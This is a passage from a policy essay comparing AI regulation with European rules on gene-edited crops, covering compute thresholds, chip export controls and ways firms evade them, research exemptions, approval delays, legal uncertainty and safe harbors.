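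A rule on sales works only if developers want to sell in the market it covers. OpenAI could hardly ignore the EU, but it might drop a country of five million people whose rules required a separate version of its model. A small country would do better to copy a larger market's rules, because companies would already comply with them.

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, but the rule also needs some connection to the country. Under the AI Act that connection is sales, and under the American chip controls it is the hardware. Tan describes how a developer can get around controls on rented chips by splitting one training run across several data centers so that no operator sees its full size, renting through a shell company, or disguising its location. Tan suggests strict identity checks for customers linked to companies on the American restricted list, with an audit when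 a customer's use passes a set amount of compute.

Controls that apply to chips wherever they are located require cloud companies to check their customers, which is expensive, and some foreign data centers might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks. Tan also warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States. This leakage would go into the regulating country, where officials could at least monitor it more easily.

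Research exemptions worked fairly well for crops. European laboratory rules were light, and gene discovery largely continued after the 2018 court ruling. An exemption carries more risk for AI. A modified plant in a greenhouse can do little harm, but an unreleased model could be stolen, or its developer could use it internally for months. A government could limit this risk by exempting only research below a compute threshold. The exemption would still cover nearly all university work, but the largest training runs would be regulated before their models were released, and some might move abroad.

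### Delay and legal uncertainty

A rule can be strict without being slow or unpredictable. In the project-value model, strict requirements mainly raise the cost of approval, delay lowers revenue, and uncertainty lowers the chance of approval that a company can count on. When Jorasch asked seed companies in the Euroseeds survey for their most important deterrents, they separately listed high costs, long approval times, labeling, and doubt about whether politicians would keep treating gene-edited plants as GMOs. Some said the ruling had kept some of their programs from starting.

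The GMO record suggests that reducing uncertainty can matter more than reducing strictness. Large companies resumed European trials once the new 2002 law was settled, even though it was stricter than the old one. Marketing approvals resumed in the same period, so settled law was not the only reason.

Delay would hurt AI developers more than seed companies because AI models become outdated faster. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score 64 days later. If Anthropic had needed a permit that took 90 days, as a permit for a European crop trial does, a free model of similar ability would have been available 26 days before Anthropic's. A rule that applied to both models would have delayed both, but a country that could bind only its own developers would have delayed them while a rival took their customers. The AI Act avoids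 this particular problem because it doesn't require companies to get a permit before releasing a general-purpose model.

Surveys of AI companies don't yet separate delay from the other burdens. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation that promotes investment, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported late launches. A third said they had removed features to comply with rules, and 60% said they had waited longer for access to frontier models. The foundation uses these figures to argue against the AI Act, but Britain is outside the EU and has no such law. Several of the best-known European delays also came from privacy and competition rules.

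Conflicts between countries' rules also burden companies, even when each rule is mild. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that differences between European, American and Chinese rules raise compliance costs, leave companies unsure of their liability, and push them to keep data in particular countries. It proposes harmonized rules and "safe harbors", which protect companies from penalties if they follow a published set of steps. A country acting alone can't harmonize rules with others, but it can offer a safe harbor, set deadlines for its own officials and accept safety tests that a developer has already done for another government, all without lowering its safety standard.
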